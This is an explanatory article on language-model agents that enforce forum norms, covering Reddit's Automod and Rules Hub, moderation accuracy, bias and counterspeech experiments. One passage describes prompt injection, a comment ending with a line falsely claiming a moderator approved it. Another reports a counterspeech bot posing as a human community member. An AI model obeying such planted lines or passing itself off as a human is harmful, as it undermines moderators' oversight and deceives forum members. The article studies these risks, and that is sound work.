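# AI agents that enforce community norms in forums shared by humans and bots

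## How forums enforce norms, and what changes when an agent does it

AI agents that enforce community norms are programs that use large language models to respond to how people behave in an online forum. Some remove posts, while others reply to abuse, draft public corrections, or tell a member which rule a comment broke. They operate in mixed forums, where both people and automated accounts take part. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that configures and runs it.

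On Reddit, which is divided into thousands of communities called subreddits, volunteers do much of this work. The reasons for delegating it to a bot are mostly practical. *Challenges in Building Moderation Bots* (Bruns, 2025), which reports on a University of Passau team that built one, lists four problems with human moderation: it is expensive, it stops when people sleep, small platforms struggle to sustain it, and users may suspect a human moderator of more bias than a machine. The team was also concerned that good moderation may require knowing the topic, the community and the particular people in the conversation, and that a bot may never know enough about any of them.

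### Rules, norms and a newcomer

A community norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how members of a forum should behave. A rule is a norm that a community or platform has written down and attached consequences to. Norms often turn into rules, according to *Coordination and Collaboration* (2022), a study of volunteer moderators in live-streaming communities. On Reddit this tends to happen after something has gone wrong. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) reports a median of seven written rules per community, with an average of about four in the quietest communities and about nine in the largest.

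A short list of written rules leaves out many of a forum's norms. In a hypothetical forum for people recovering from opioid addiction, the written rules forbid insults, selling and going off topic. A member writes that she has relapsed after eight months. Within minutes, a newcomer kindly tells her that she should stop seeing the friends she was with and ask her doctor about going back on medication. He has broken no written rule, but the regulars answer a relapse with their own experience and never with instructions, as anyone who has read the forum for a month knows. Nobody upvotes his comment, and two people reply to her without acknowledging it.

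*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) notes that social sanctions usually take the form of silence, avoidance or exclusion, none of which tells the offender what they did wrong. Some forums write their norms down. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) collected 42 written rules from five opioid-recovery subreddits and sorted them into six kinds, one of which tells members to avoid prescriptive guidance. Newcomers also learn norms that no rules page teaches. In communities that expect a lot of conformity, they pick up vocabulary and style that they may not use anywhere else on Reddit, according to *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026).

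Moderators can also enforce rules less strictly than they are written. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, studied 13 communities and found that moderators in every one relaxed the rules at certain times or in certain places. A chat server about UFOs banned personal attacks and spam, but it had a "conflict-resolution" channel where members called each other names for hours and moderators removed only slurs, stereotypes and bullying. An agent that had only the rules page would have shut the channel down.

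A moderator who sees the newcomer's comment can respond in two ways. Hard moderation removes content or excludes users. Soft moderation uses speech to influence behaviour, without removing anything or anyone. The Passau team's examples include asking someone to elaborate, objecting to their tone, reminding them of a norm and checking a fact. Moderators often combine the two approaches. In one small group, Abonizio and colleagues watched a moderator quietly remove a petition that a long-standing member had posted, then add a comment explaining the rule against solicitation and why it mattered. Many moderators in that study called such coaching the most meaningful part of the job, and they wanted help with it but did not want a machine to take it over.

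### Counterspeech and its two audiences

Counterspeech is a direct reply to hateful or abusive speech, meant to influence its author or other readers. It is a form of soft moderation that doesn't require a moderator's powers, so any member or bot with an account can attempt it. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) reviews 90 papers on the practice. Counterspeech can include citing facts, pointing out hypocrisy, warning of consequences, joking, and expressing empathy for the author or the target.

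*The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021) quotes a definition from the Dangerous Speech Project under which counterspeech can succeed in two ways. The author of the harmful speech may stop, or the audience may become more convinced that such speech is unacceptable, even if the author does not change. The second depends on bystanders, users who read an exchange without having started it. Chung and colleagues report that counterspeakers aim at bystanders more often than at the author.

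The same message can work well with one group and badly with another. One study in the review found that correcting false claims in hateful material made participants more willing to see violence as legitimate. This is an example of backlash, a reaction that worsens the behaviour enforcement was meant to curb or turns users against the enforcer. Another study found that factual correction supported the people targeted by the hate and made them less likely to respond with hate. An experiment that tracks only the author's later posts therefore cannot establish whether a reply was worth making.

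### What an agent can do that a filter cannot

A rule-based bot acts when a post matches a fixed pattern, such as a banned word or a link to a blocked site. An agent, which is a program built on a language model, reads the situation and chooses its own actions, such as replying to a post, flagging it or removing it.

The most obvious difference between an agent and a list of banned words is interpretation. Abonizio and colleagues describe a comment in a forum about gender and identity that contained the phrase "I'm a real woman", which could have been an affirmation or a jab at trans women. The moderator looked up the user's history, found activity in anti-trans communities, and removed both the comment and the user. No list of banned words could have caught the comment, but an agent given the thread and the user's history at least has the information needed to make the same judgment. The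 usual way to set up such an agent is policy-as-prompt, which Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, define as giving a language model the moderation policy as written instructions and asking it to apply them to each post. Changing the policy then only requires editing those instructions.

The evidence so far suggests that models are not very good at picking up norms their instructions leave out. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models comments from 15 subreddits and asked which ones the community had voted into its top 5 percent. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model working only from instructions scored 0.62, while a much smaller model trained on each community's own comments scored 0.74. With plain instructions, the large models missed over 80 percent of what communities valued,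 especially inside references and casual humour. The large models were GPT-4o, its smaller version and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. Votes are also a rough proxy for norms.

Wynn and colleagues tested whether newcomer agents could learn a group's hidden norm, such as replacing the word "because" with a made-up one. The group's agents shared their reasoning on hard exam questions only with those who followed the norm, and replied "No response" to anyone else. Newcomers that had only a memory of the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when they ran on a frontier model. Adding a component dedicated to inferring norms helped a good deal, but the agents then also copied the group's irrelevant habits. The norms were deliberately silly so that nothing in the training data could help. A model entering a recovery forum would have an easier time, since its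 training data includes thousands of conversations about recovery.

An agent can also tell a newcomer why it removed their particular comment, whereas a filter attaches the same notice to every removal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a written policy and returns an explanation with every label. Neumann and colleagues argue that this does not amount to accountability, because a model cannot answer for its decisions, and that it should therefore only assist the humans who can.

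An agent also doesn't have to wait for someone to report a post. The Passau bot scores each comment on nine features and steps in when the combined score passes a threshold, which hate speech always does. A language model then writes the reply. Whoever sets the threshold decides how often people in the forum get corrected.

One model can also serve thousands of forums, so any blind spot it has affects all of them. Human moderators are inconsistent, and Abonizio and colleagues saw two of them reach different conclusions from the same evidence. That inconsistency is unfair to whoever gets the harsher decision, but it also keeps one moderator's bad judgment from spreading to every forum.

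### Four sources of norms

Suppose the recovery forum now has an agent. Four parties have norms that it might apply to the newcomer's comment.

The community would leave the comment up and have someone tell him, privately and gently, that people here speak from experience. The platform, the company that hosts the forum, has site-wide rules against things like threats and spam. He has broken none of them, so under those rules the agent would do nothing. Suppose the operator is a health charity that is worried about liability and has instructed the agent to remove anything resembling medical advice. Under those instructions, the agent would remove the comment. The fourth party is the developer, the company that trained the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, includes a default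 that operators cannot override: where life is at risk, Claude should point users to emergency services or give basic safety information. A model with that training might well leave the newcomer's sensible advice up and add a helpline number underneath.

A single kind comment can therefore lead to a private reminder, no action, deletion or a helpline number, depending on whose judgment the agent follows. In practice the parties overlap, since volunteer moderators or the platform may operate the agent. The agent is most likely to overlook the community's judgment, because nobody in this forum has written it down.

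AI companies have already ranked the parties in case they conflict. Askell and colleagues compare the operator to a business owner who takes on staff from an agency whose own norms of conduct come first. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that runs from OpenAI through developers (called operators here) to users. It has a small set of hard rules that developers and users cannot override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Neumann and colleagues conclude that a forum community that puts its rules in a prompt is adding one layer of rules beneath the AI company's own.

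The developers argue that the top layer is thin and that some of it protects members. Claude, for example, should never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, whatever the operator prefers. But Askell and colleagues distinguish "principals", whose instructions the model should give weight to, from other people in a conversation, whose interests matter but whose instructions do not bind it. Someone whose post an agent merely reviews seems to belong to the second group. This makes sense as a way to stop people from talking their way out of a removal, but it also means that the newcomer needs a human to appeal to.

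An agent also falls back on its developer's values where its instructions leave something open. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to a 2025 Claude model and compared its answers with data from 90 countries. The model's answers correlated most strongly with those from Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Pourdavood then recast the questions as requests for personal advice, each opening with a sentence that named the writer's country. Across twelve countries, the model's tone shifted a little but it kept the same positions. One sentence about a country is a much weaker signal than a page of forum rules, and Pourdavood deliberately picked questions on which nations disagree, so this doesn't prove that an agent will ignore the rules it gets. The concern is with matters the rules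 don't cover, such as advice after a relapse.

### Legitimacy and lock-in

If the agent deletes his comment, the newcomer may fairly ask what gives it the right. An enforcer is legitimate if people accept, or ought to accept, its right to decide even when they lose. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, distinguish these two senses. An authority is legitimate in the descriptive sense if those subject to it accept it, and in the normative sense if something justifies its power, such as a fair procedure or a democratic mandate. The two can differ, since users might happily accept an agent that nobody authorised or resent one they voted for.

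Pan and colleagues tested how readily US Facebook users accepted moderation decisions, varying at random whether each decision supposedly came from paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants accepted decisions from expert panels more readily than those from algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had supposedly made it. The study left out community moderation, and its "algorithm" gave no reasons and answered no questions, so users could respond differently to an agent in a small forum. Even so, when users approve of an agent in a survey, their approval may mostly reflect that they liked its decisions.

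Value lock-in is a state in which norms become very hard for the people living under them to revise. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill discussed it at the scale of whole societies, then considers a smaller version in which an AI system holds one person's preferences in place. A forum lies between these two scales. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) describes a feedback loop in which a model reproduces the norms of the period its training text came from, people who use the model adopt its language, and their writing trains the next model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) gives a mathematical version, in which enough mutual trust between people and an AI can make a false belief permanent, though fact-checking counteracts this. In forums, Neumann and colleagues expect a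 more mundane process, in which moderators reword their guidelines to stop the model misreading them, until the guidelines contain only what the model can apply.

Suppose that in two years the regulars of the recovery forum come to think that advice about medication saves lives. If people enforce the norm against such advice, it fades as they stop objecting. *ProgressGym* (2024) treats human-driven moral progress of this kind, such as the abolition of slavery, as the historical counterweight to lock-in. If an agent enforces the norm, somebody also has to change its prompt, and if the resistance comes from the model's training, the forum can only switch models. But a prompt takes a minute to edit, while the habits of twenty volunteers may take years to change. Whether the agent slows or speeds up the change in the norm depends on who can edit the prompt.

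### Five questions for every case

Anyone judging an agent that enforces norms, in whatever forum, needs answers to five questions.

1. Whose norms does it enforce: the community's, the platform's, the operator's or the developer's?
2. Who has the last word when a member objects, and can that person actually overrule the agent?
3. What effect does the enforcement have on the author, and what effect on the bystanders?
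4. How do people react, to the decision itself and to learning that a machine made it?
5. How easily can the community reverse a single decision, the norm behind it, or the choice to use an agent at all?

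## Reddit: from keyword filters to a model that reads the intent of a rule

On Reddit, volunteer moderators write the rules of their own subreddits and do most of the enforcing. According to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)*, a filing under a Californian transparency law, they do this mostly without the company's involvement, while employees enforce a site-wide Content Policy. In 2026 the company began offering moderators a language model that enforces their rules for them. Moderators still write the rules, but whether the norms remain the community's in practice depends on how well the model interprets those rules and how much the moderators let it do.

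### AutoModerator

AutoModerator, or Automod, is a rule-based bot that the moderators of any subreddit can program. The programmer Chad Birch wrote the first version in 2012, and Reddit built it into the site in 2015. On a settings page, moderators write rules that each pair a condition with an action. The condition might be a phrase in the text, a link to a particular website, the age of the author's account or the number of times the post has been reported. The action might be to remove the post, hold it for review or reply with a fixed message. Moderators also use regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, to match variations such as the usual misspellings of a slur.

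The recovery forum from the previous section shows the limits of keyword filters. Suppose its moderators want to stop members from giving instructions to someone who has relapsed, so they write an Automod entry that holds every comment containing "you should". It catches the newcomer who told a woman that she should stop seeing her friends, but it also catches "you should be proud of those eight months" and misses "stop seeing those people". If the moderators keep patching the entry for years, they end up with a long file that perhaps one of them understands. Horne (2026) notes in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that some subreddits run on Automod rules whose author has since disappeared.

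Human moderators often undo what such bots do. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million approvals and removals from the public logs of 24 subreddits. The logs cover the five years up to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they mostly show the older kind of bot. In about one case in seven, at least two moderators made opposite decisions about the same content, and almost half of these disputes involved a bot. When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the content 95 percent of the time, whereas humans who acted first approved it 69 percent of the time. In disputes that a bot opened and a human closed, the bot usually removed the content and a human approved it directly afterwards.

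Those percentages cover only the cases in which somebody disagreed. Bots took about 1.9 million of the logged actions, while the disputed cases involving a bot account for some 267,000 actions, including those by humans. So most bot decisions stood, although some may have stood because no human reviewed them. The 24 subreddits volunteered to publish their logs, and most deal with politics or other contentious subjects.

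### Rules Hub

Rules Hub uses a language model instead of keyword patterns. Moderators write a rule in ordinary language, and the model checks whether a post or comment violates the rule's intent. Moderators choose which rules the model enforces and what happens after a match. Reddit lists three options, "send to queue, filter, or remove", in a statement quoted in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026). A queued post goes on a list for moderators to review, a filtered post stays hidden until a moderator approves it, and a removed post is taken down without human review. Moderators can test a rule on old posts before they switch it on, and afterwards they can read logs of why the system acted.

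Reddit tested Rules Hub for several months with moderators from more than 700 communities, under 1 percent of the 100,000-plus on the site. In August 2026 it opened the tool to newly created communities, starting with those founded on or after July 5. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), which reposts the company's changelogs, records that Reddit began extending access on September 9 to communities with no Automod settings and to moderators who had recently signed up for early access. Reddit has said that a broader release will follow later in 2026, but its October changelog listed no further step towards one. Established communities that rely on Automod could therefore still join only through early access.

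Reddit plans for Rules Hub and two companion tools to eventually take over Automod's enforcement work. Automod's other functions will stay, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), and Reddit has promised not to change any community's existing enforcement until moderators have helped test the replacement. Reddit concedes that Rules Hub isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

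Starting with new communities is sensible because they have no old settings to break. But a month-old forum has hardly any unwritten norms, so success there will be weak evidence of how the model would do in one that has developed them over ten years.

Moderators of established communities have been less enthusiastic. Scott, in *Reddit mods*, relays complaints from r/modnews, where Reddit announces changes to moderators. One moderator wrote that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only 2 of their community's 8 rules. Another told Reddit to stop fixing things that weren't broken. Reddit's vice president of community reportedly answered that the tool was "not even close" to replacing Automod yet, but that migration remained the goal. The evidence is thin because the count comes from one moderator of one community, and the source is a news brief that appears to be machine-written.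 In its September changelog, however, Reddit also indicated that coverage had been incomplete, announcing that a better model would let Rules Hub cover some rules it "couldn't previously support".

A model could end up able to apply only two rules out of eight because some rules can't be judged from a post alone. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) reprints the seven rules of hci.social, a server on the decentralised network Mastodon. One forbids harassment based on characteristics such as gender or religion, which a model can often judge from the post alone. Under another, members must respect other people's right to leave a conversation. To apply it, the model would need information about whether the recipient had already asked to be left alone. Members are also expected to speak up when they see misbehaviour, but they break that rule by staying silent, so there is no post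 for the model to judge.

Reddit's rules vary in the same way. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) studied the rules of 100,000 subreddits and found that the rules depend on each community's context but share common characteristics across the site. A company that builds one tool for all communities will presumably get the common rules working first. The rules it doesn't yet handle are likely to be the ones that make a community distinctive.

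Some of the resistance comes from distrust of the company. In 2023 Reddit raised the price of access to its data, which forced several popular third-party apps to shut down and set off a protest across the site. Now it is ending the remaining public access in March 2027, and communities have to move the bots they run to Reddit's Developer Platform before then. A community that dislikes Rules Hub may still be able to run its own agent, but only under terms that Reddit sets.

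### How a rule becomes a prompt

Rules Hub appears to be a form of policy-as-prompt. Suppose the recovery forum finally writes down its norm about advice. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The moderators write a rule: "Answer a relapse from your own experience. Don't tell people what to do."
2. Software combines the rule with a new comment, and perhaps with the post it replies to, and asks the model whether the comment breaks the rule.
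3. The model returns a label and, in many systems, a short reason.
4. The software carries out whatever action the moderators have attached to that label.
5. The moderators read the log, find the mistakes and reword the rule.

A capable model should easily tell the newcomer's "you should stop seeing those friends" from a regular's "I had to stop seeing mine". But it may flag "call an ambulance now and don't let yourself fall asleep" because that is an instruction, though any regular would know to allow it. The moderators can then add an exception for emergencies, and later another for members who ask outright to be told what to do. The method's main attraction is that they can make these changes without retraining a model.

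Neumann and colleagues think the ease is deceptive. The moderators' rule still ranks below the developer's, and the model is supposed to follow it only where the two agree. Members of a recovery forum who are tapering off a drug may need to compare doses frankly. If the developer has trained the model to treat all talk of doses as dangerous, the moderators can write a rule that welcomes such talk, but they can't be sure the model will follow it.

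Moderators also can't be sure that their prompt will work against a hostile user. Neumann and colleagues point to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside the content it is reading. For example, a comment could end with a line claiming that a moderator has already approved it. Some moderators may respond by keeping their prompt secret so that it is harder to evade, but then the rules members read would differ from the ones the model applies.

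Neumann and colleagues also worry about the effect on moderators. People learn what a rule means by applying it, arguing over the awkward cases and sometimes changing their minds. If the model applies the rules instead, the community loses the expertise it needs to notice that a rule has gone wrong. The rewording in step 5 makes this worse because it narrows the guidelines to what the model can apply.

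The paper offers this as an argument and does not measure how quickly moderators lose their skill. The logs that Alipour and colleagues studied offer some indirect support. In 11,587 pairs of contradictory decisions by two human moderators, the moderator who reversed the other's decision had on average 51 days' more experience. That suggests experience matters, although 51 days is a small gap when some moderators have served for years.

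### What supporters can answer

The best reply to Neumann and colleagues is that they compare the model with a team of moderators deliberating together, and many posts never get that kind of review. Usually a keyword filter checks a post first. Filters like these produced the wave of removals in Alipour's logs that humans then reversed, and they can't tell an insult from somebody quoting one. A model that gets the intent right most of the time could be a more humane first check.

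Automod already takes a large share of decisions out of moderators' hands, and only people who can read regular expressions can understand its settings. Every moderator on the team can read, dispute and change a rule written in plain English. On this view, step 5 is itself a kind of deliberation. That seems right to me only as long as the moderators read the logs, and they may not, since the tool is promoted as a way to give them less to read.

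In a July 2026 post carried by Releasebot, Reddit reported that its automated systems now act on hate and violence within five seconds of detecting it, down from hours, and that users' exposure to potentially harmful content had fallen by more than 40 percent. These systems enforce Reddit's site-wide rules, which are broader and better defined than most community rules, so Rules Hub may not do as well.

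Reddit also reported more than 200 percent more enforcement actions and over 40 percent fewer false positives, which are legitimate posts it removed. The second figure could mean that the number of mistaken removals fell by 40 percent, which would be a clear improvement. It could also mean that the share of removals that were mistaken fell by 40 percent. In that case, if removals tripled, Reddit removed about 1.8 times as many legitimate posts as before.

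Supporters can also argue that a model would be more consistent. Human moderators contradict each other often enough that the outcome for a user may depend on who is on duty. The volunteers also need the help. Alipour and colleagues cite an estimate that moderators' unpaid work on Reddit is worth at least $3.4 million a year, along with research on how many of them burn out.

### How well models apply a community's rules

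Early results were mixed. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 subreddits and compared its decisions with those of the moderators. Its median accuracy was 64 percent. When it flagged a comment, it was usually right, with a median precision of 83 percent, so most of its errors were failures to flag comments that moderators had removed.

*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) tested how useful written rules are to a model, using 100 items from each of 97 subreddits. Models given the subreddit's identity did better than models without it, but ChatGPT did no better with the subreddit's name and official rules than with the name alone. The paper concludes that outsiders often can't infer the criteria behind the more specific rules from their text.

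That result makes the complaint about unwritten norms more serious by extending it to written rules. "No low-effort posts" is a written rule, but only the moderators' past decisions show what it means. A stronger model will read the rule better than ChatGPT did, but the rule still won't contain that information. The obvious source is the record of what moderators have removed and approved. Members' votes are another source, and Goyal and colleagues used them to label the comments on which they trained their small models.

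More recent work suggests that no single set-up suits every system. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (October 2026) tested whether two systems, Jev and Laya, could identify which rule a comment had broken, if any. Jev caught more violations and named the right rule more often with one kind of information than with another. Laya's results depended more on which rules it had to choose from. In some set-ups that restricted the choice of rules, Laya became more likely to answer "No rules broken".

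A community can also try to write down its unwritten norms. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* compared the highest- and lowest-rated replies to 50 posts from five opioid-recovery subreddits to infer what members seemed to reward, then added norms from 61 published articles. This took several trained people, which is a lot to ask of volunteers, but the resulting list could go into an agent's prompt. The study also found that 35 percent of GPT-4's replies to people seeking support broke the norm against prescriptive guidance. GPT-4 is an old model and was giving support, not moderating, but a forum might still want to check that when its agent explains a violation, the explanation doesn't break the same norm.

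Some cases would remain hard even with complete information. Alipour and colleagues found that language models did worse on disputed cases than on undisputed ones, and agreed with moderators more consistently about removals than about approvals. Disputes were relatively common over trolling and over brigading, in which members of one community descend on another. Both require moderators to guess what somebody meant. Spam and formatting errors made up a larger share of the undisputed cases. Rules Hub's main advantage over Automod is that it can judge intent, but experienced humans disagree about intent. Some of these posts may have no correct answer, so the only sensible setting is to send them to the queue.

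### Why most flags can be wrong

A model can be accurate and still be wrong most of the times it flags something. Suppose that 2 percent of a forum's 10,000 comments, or 200, break a rule, and that a model catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 3 percent of everything else. It correctly flags 180 comments but also flags 294 of the 9,800 that break no rule, so only 38 percent of its flags are right.

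Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged comments. If they go to the queue, the moderators find nine tenths of the violations by reading 474 comments instead of 10,000, which is a very good result. If the model removes them, 294 people lose a comment that broke no rule, and the moderators may hear only from those who complain.

The same model's flags would be right more often where more comments break the rules. In a forum where 10 percent of comments break a rule, 77 percent of its flags would be right. On a test where half the comments break a rule, 97 percent would be right. Researchers often build tests with an even split, as both Goyal and Alipour did, because it makes models easier to compare. A moderator who sees 97 percent precision on such a test should expect much lower precision in a forum where few comments break a rule.

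In a quiet forum, cutting false alarms helps most. If the model wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of innocent comments instead of 3 percent, 79 percent of its flags would be right. Rules Hub lets moderators test a rule on old posts to estimate their own figure. They also need to read some of the posts the model left alone to find the 20 violations it missed.

### Whose comments the model misreads

The 294 mistakes won't be spread evenly among members. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that models trained on widely used sets of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The models had learned this bias from the human labels. If a tenth of a forum's innocent comments are in a dialect that the model wrongly flags twice as often, their writers will receive nearly a fifth of the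 wrongful flags.

Those classifiers were older, but the problem persists. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) ran five million queries through five commercial moderation services. The services too often flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that opposed hate, and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also let through too much hate written in coded terms. A forum for one of these groups could therefore have its members' jokes removed while veiled attacks on them stay up.

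Community rules might help here, since moderators can allow members to use a reclaimed word about themselves. Automod can't apply such a rule because it matches the word regardless of who uses it. A language model might be able to, if it gets enough of the conversation to work out who is talking about whom.

Neumann and colleagues list weaker performance in non-English text as one reason platforms haven't widely let these models moderate on their own, though they note that people expect the gap to become negligible as models improve. In July 2026, Reddit announced faster enforcement against hate and violence, but the system covered only English text, with more languages to follow.

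### Does automated enforcement change behaviour?

Moderators want to prevent violations as well as catch them. There is good evidence on prevention from Reddit, most of it older than Rules Hub.

The simplest intervention is to post the rules where people will see them. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions*, Matias (2019) tested this in a science community with 13 million subscribers. Software chose at random which discussions would open with an announcement of the community's rules. In those discussions, newcomers' compliance rose by more than 8 percentage points, and the number of newcomers taking part rose by 70 percent on average. Matias had reasoned that visible rules would reassure people who stay away for fear of harassment, so part of the effect on behaviour may come from a change in which newcomers take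 part.

Members' views of how a subreddit is governed improve as soon as its moderators add a rule, but the effect weakens after six months. The rules most strongly associated with favourable views cover who may take part, how to format and tag posts, and commercial activity. Automod can check many of these rules quite well, which may be one reason moderators are reluctant to give it up.

Post Guidance, one of the two companion tools to Rules Hub, checks a draft against rules set by moderators while someone is still writing, and can show the author a message or block the post. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) tested the tool in a randomised experiment with 97,616 posters in 33 subreddits over 63 days. The tool increased the number of posts that were still up after 72 hours, and moderators had fewer reports to review by hand. Posters' later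 activity in those communities didn't change, so the warnings don't seem to have driven people away or taught them to post more.

According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Reddit extended the tool in March 2026 to check links in a draft against a community's rules and scan the titles of image posts, although it couldn't yet read the images.

A warning before posting also makes false alarms much less harmful. In the illustrative forum, the 294 people whose innocent comments the model flagged would see a message and post anyway, provided the moderators had set the tool to warn rather than block. If a model often misreads a rule, using it to warn people is much safer than using it to remove their comments.

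Explaining why a post was removed seems to help. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that people who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The study was observational, and moderators may put more effort into explaining removals to people who seem likely to improve. But the comparison between humans and bots is encouraging for automating explanations, because bots in 2019 could only send prewritten messages. A later section covers how users judge a decision when they know a machine made it.

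None of these three studies tested a language model. They show that telling people about a rule can work, and that a simple program can do it. A model could extend this to rules that no pattern can express, by giving a relevant warning or reason. Reddit took a step in that direction in the same March update, which added AI-suggested removal reasons for moderators. In October it also began testing automatic notices to people whose posts a moderator had removed without giving a reason. The notices link to the post but don't explain why it was removed.

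## Automated replies to people who post hate: field experiments on Twitter/X and Reddit

On Reddit, the software that warns people about a rule can often block the post too, but a stranger who replies to a racist tweet can only hope that the person who posted it listens. Researchers have tested whether people listen to such replies, mostly by replying to real people on Twitter (now X) from accounts that looked like ordinary users. In some of the newer experiments, language models wrote the replies.

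Short fixed replies have led to small improvements in some experiments and none in others. There is less evidence on model-written replies, and the most striking finding, that they backfire, is weaker than it sounds.

### Before language models

*Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (Munger, 2016), an early experiment, tested whether it matters who replies. It sent rebukes to white men who had harassed other Twitter users with an anti-black slur, 231 of them according to Engadget's *'White' Twitter bots can help curb racism* (2016). According to VICE News' *Twitter bots can fight racism if they're white and popular*, the rebukes came from four accounts, two with a white cartoon face and two with a black one. In each pair, one account had 500 followers and the other had two.

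All four accounts sent the same message, a reminder that such language hurts real people. In general, only men who heard from the white account with 500 followers used the slur less. One group of men posted more racist comments after hearing from the black account with two followers. The groups were small, averaging fewer than 60 men each, but the effect of the message seemed to depend on whether the man could see the sender as a member of his own group and as someone with a following.

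Later experiments kept the sender constant and varied the message. In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) studied 1,350 people who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets. They randomly assigned each person to receive no reply, an appeal to empathy, a warning or a joke. The appeals pointed out how much such language hurts the group it targets, and the warnings mentioned that friends and family could see the tweet. The jokes were animal pictures with captions asking the author to stop tweeting.

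Users who got the empathy message were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the xenophobic tweet than the control group, which got no reply. That is about one extra deletion for every 12 replies. Over the next four weeks, they also posted 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets on average. The warnings and jokes had no clear effect. However, the empathy group posted about 92 fewer tweets in total, and the xenophobic share of their tweets did not fall significantly, so the message may have only made them tweet less.

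Some of this could be luck. The extra deletions had a p-value of 0.009, meaning that a difference at least this large would have a 0.9% probability if the replies had no effect. Researchers conventionally look for a p-value below 0.05, but this one rose to 0.053 once Hangartner and colleagues allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. A joint test across four of the outcomes did support some effect of empathy (p=0.017).

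Several of the same researchers ran a larger follow-up from November 2021 to January 2022 with 2,102 people who had posted hateful tweets, described in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate speech* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025). Some replies asked the person to imagine reading the tweet as a member of the group it attacked, or to recall the last time somebody had attacked them online. Others mentioned a friend who got tweets like this and found them hurtful. For comparison, one set of replies only expressed disapproval.

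In the control group, 5.1 percent of users deleted their tweet, compared with 6.6 percent after replies that expressed disapproval and 8.7 percent after replies that asked for a change of perspective. Compared with the control group, the perspective replies led to one extra deletion for every 28 replies, a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p=0.012). There was no clear change in how much hate the users posted afterwards. Xenophobic tweets fell from 0.6 to 0.3 percent of everything they posted, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p=0.178).

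The answers users wrote to these replies were much more discouraging. Of the 418 answers that Gennaro and colleagues read, 180 repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the account that sent the reply, and only 13 apologised. Anyone who sent such replies and judged them by the answers would probably stop sending them, even though they were getting some tweets deleted.

People ran the accounts in both of these experiments. For *Artificial intelligence against hate*, Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021) used a bot on Reddit instead. Science in Poland reports that the bot appeared as a new user in a channel known for sexist comments and hatred of women, and politely objected whenever somebody posted something hateful. Slides from Samurai Labs, the Polish company that helped develop it, present it as a Reddit user called James Walker, apparently a jazz fan. Some of the bot's messages claimed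 that most people there made their points without hurtful language. Others praised respectful self-expression in general, or reminded the person who had posted that there were real people on the other side of the screen.

*Artificial Intelligence Against Hate* reports that all three kinds of message reduced verbal aggression compared with a control group that got no reply. This is encouraging, but the study was a quasi-experiment without full random assignment, and four of its seven authors worked for Samurai Labs. Aggression was also rare to begin with. In the first three months of 2019, the company counted 1,192 aggressive comments out of 132,086 (0.9 percent), so the figure could have changed noticeably if a few heavy posters calmed down or left. The low rate makes the bot's claim about "most of us here" true, but the bot was new to the community and was posing as a member.

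Public correction can also backfire on topics other than hate. Mosleh and colleagues (2021) publicly corrected Twitter users who had shared false news, and those users then shared lower-quality content than before.

### A labelled bot under Polish tweets

*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, Łukasik et al., 2023) reports what it describes as the first live test of model-written counterspeech, run in late summer 2023. Four times a day, software fetched recent Polish tweets about Ukrainian refugees, and a classifier picked out the hateful ones. For a randomly chosen half of these, GPT-4 drafted replies of up to 200 characters using 23 vetted articles. A person then had 45 minutes to approve each draft. The account, which identified itself as a bot, posted 753 replies, and 729 hateful tweets served as the control group.

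Podolak and colleagues mainly measured engagement, which they define as the likes a tweet gained divided by the views it gained over the following days. Among original tweets that gained at least ten views, those with a bot reply got 2.7 likes per hundred views, 23 percent below the control group's 3.5 (p=0.027).

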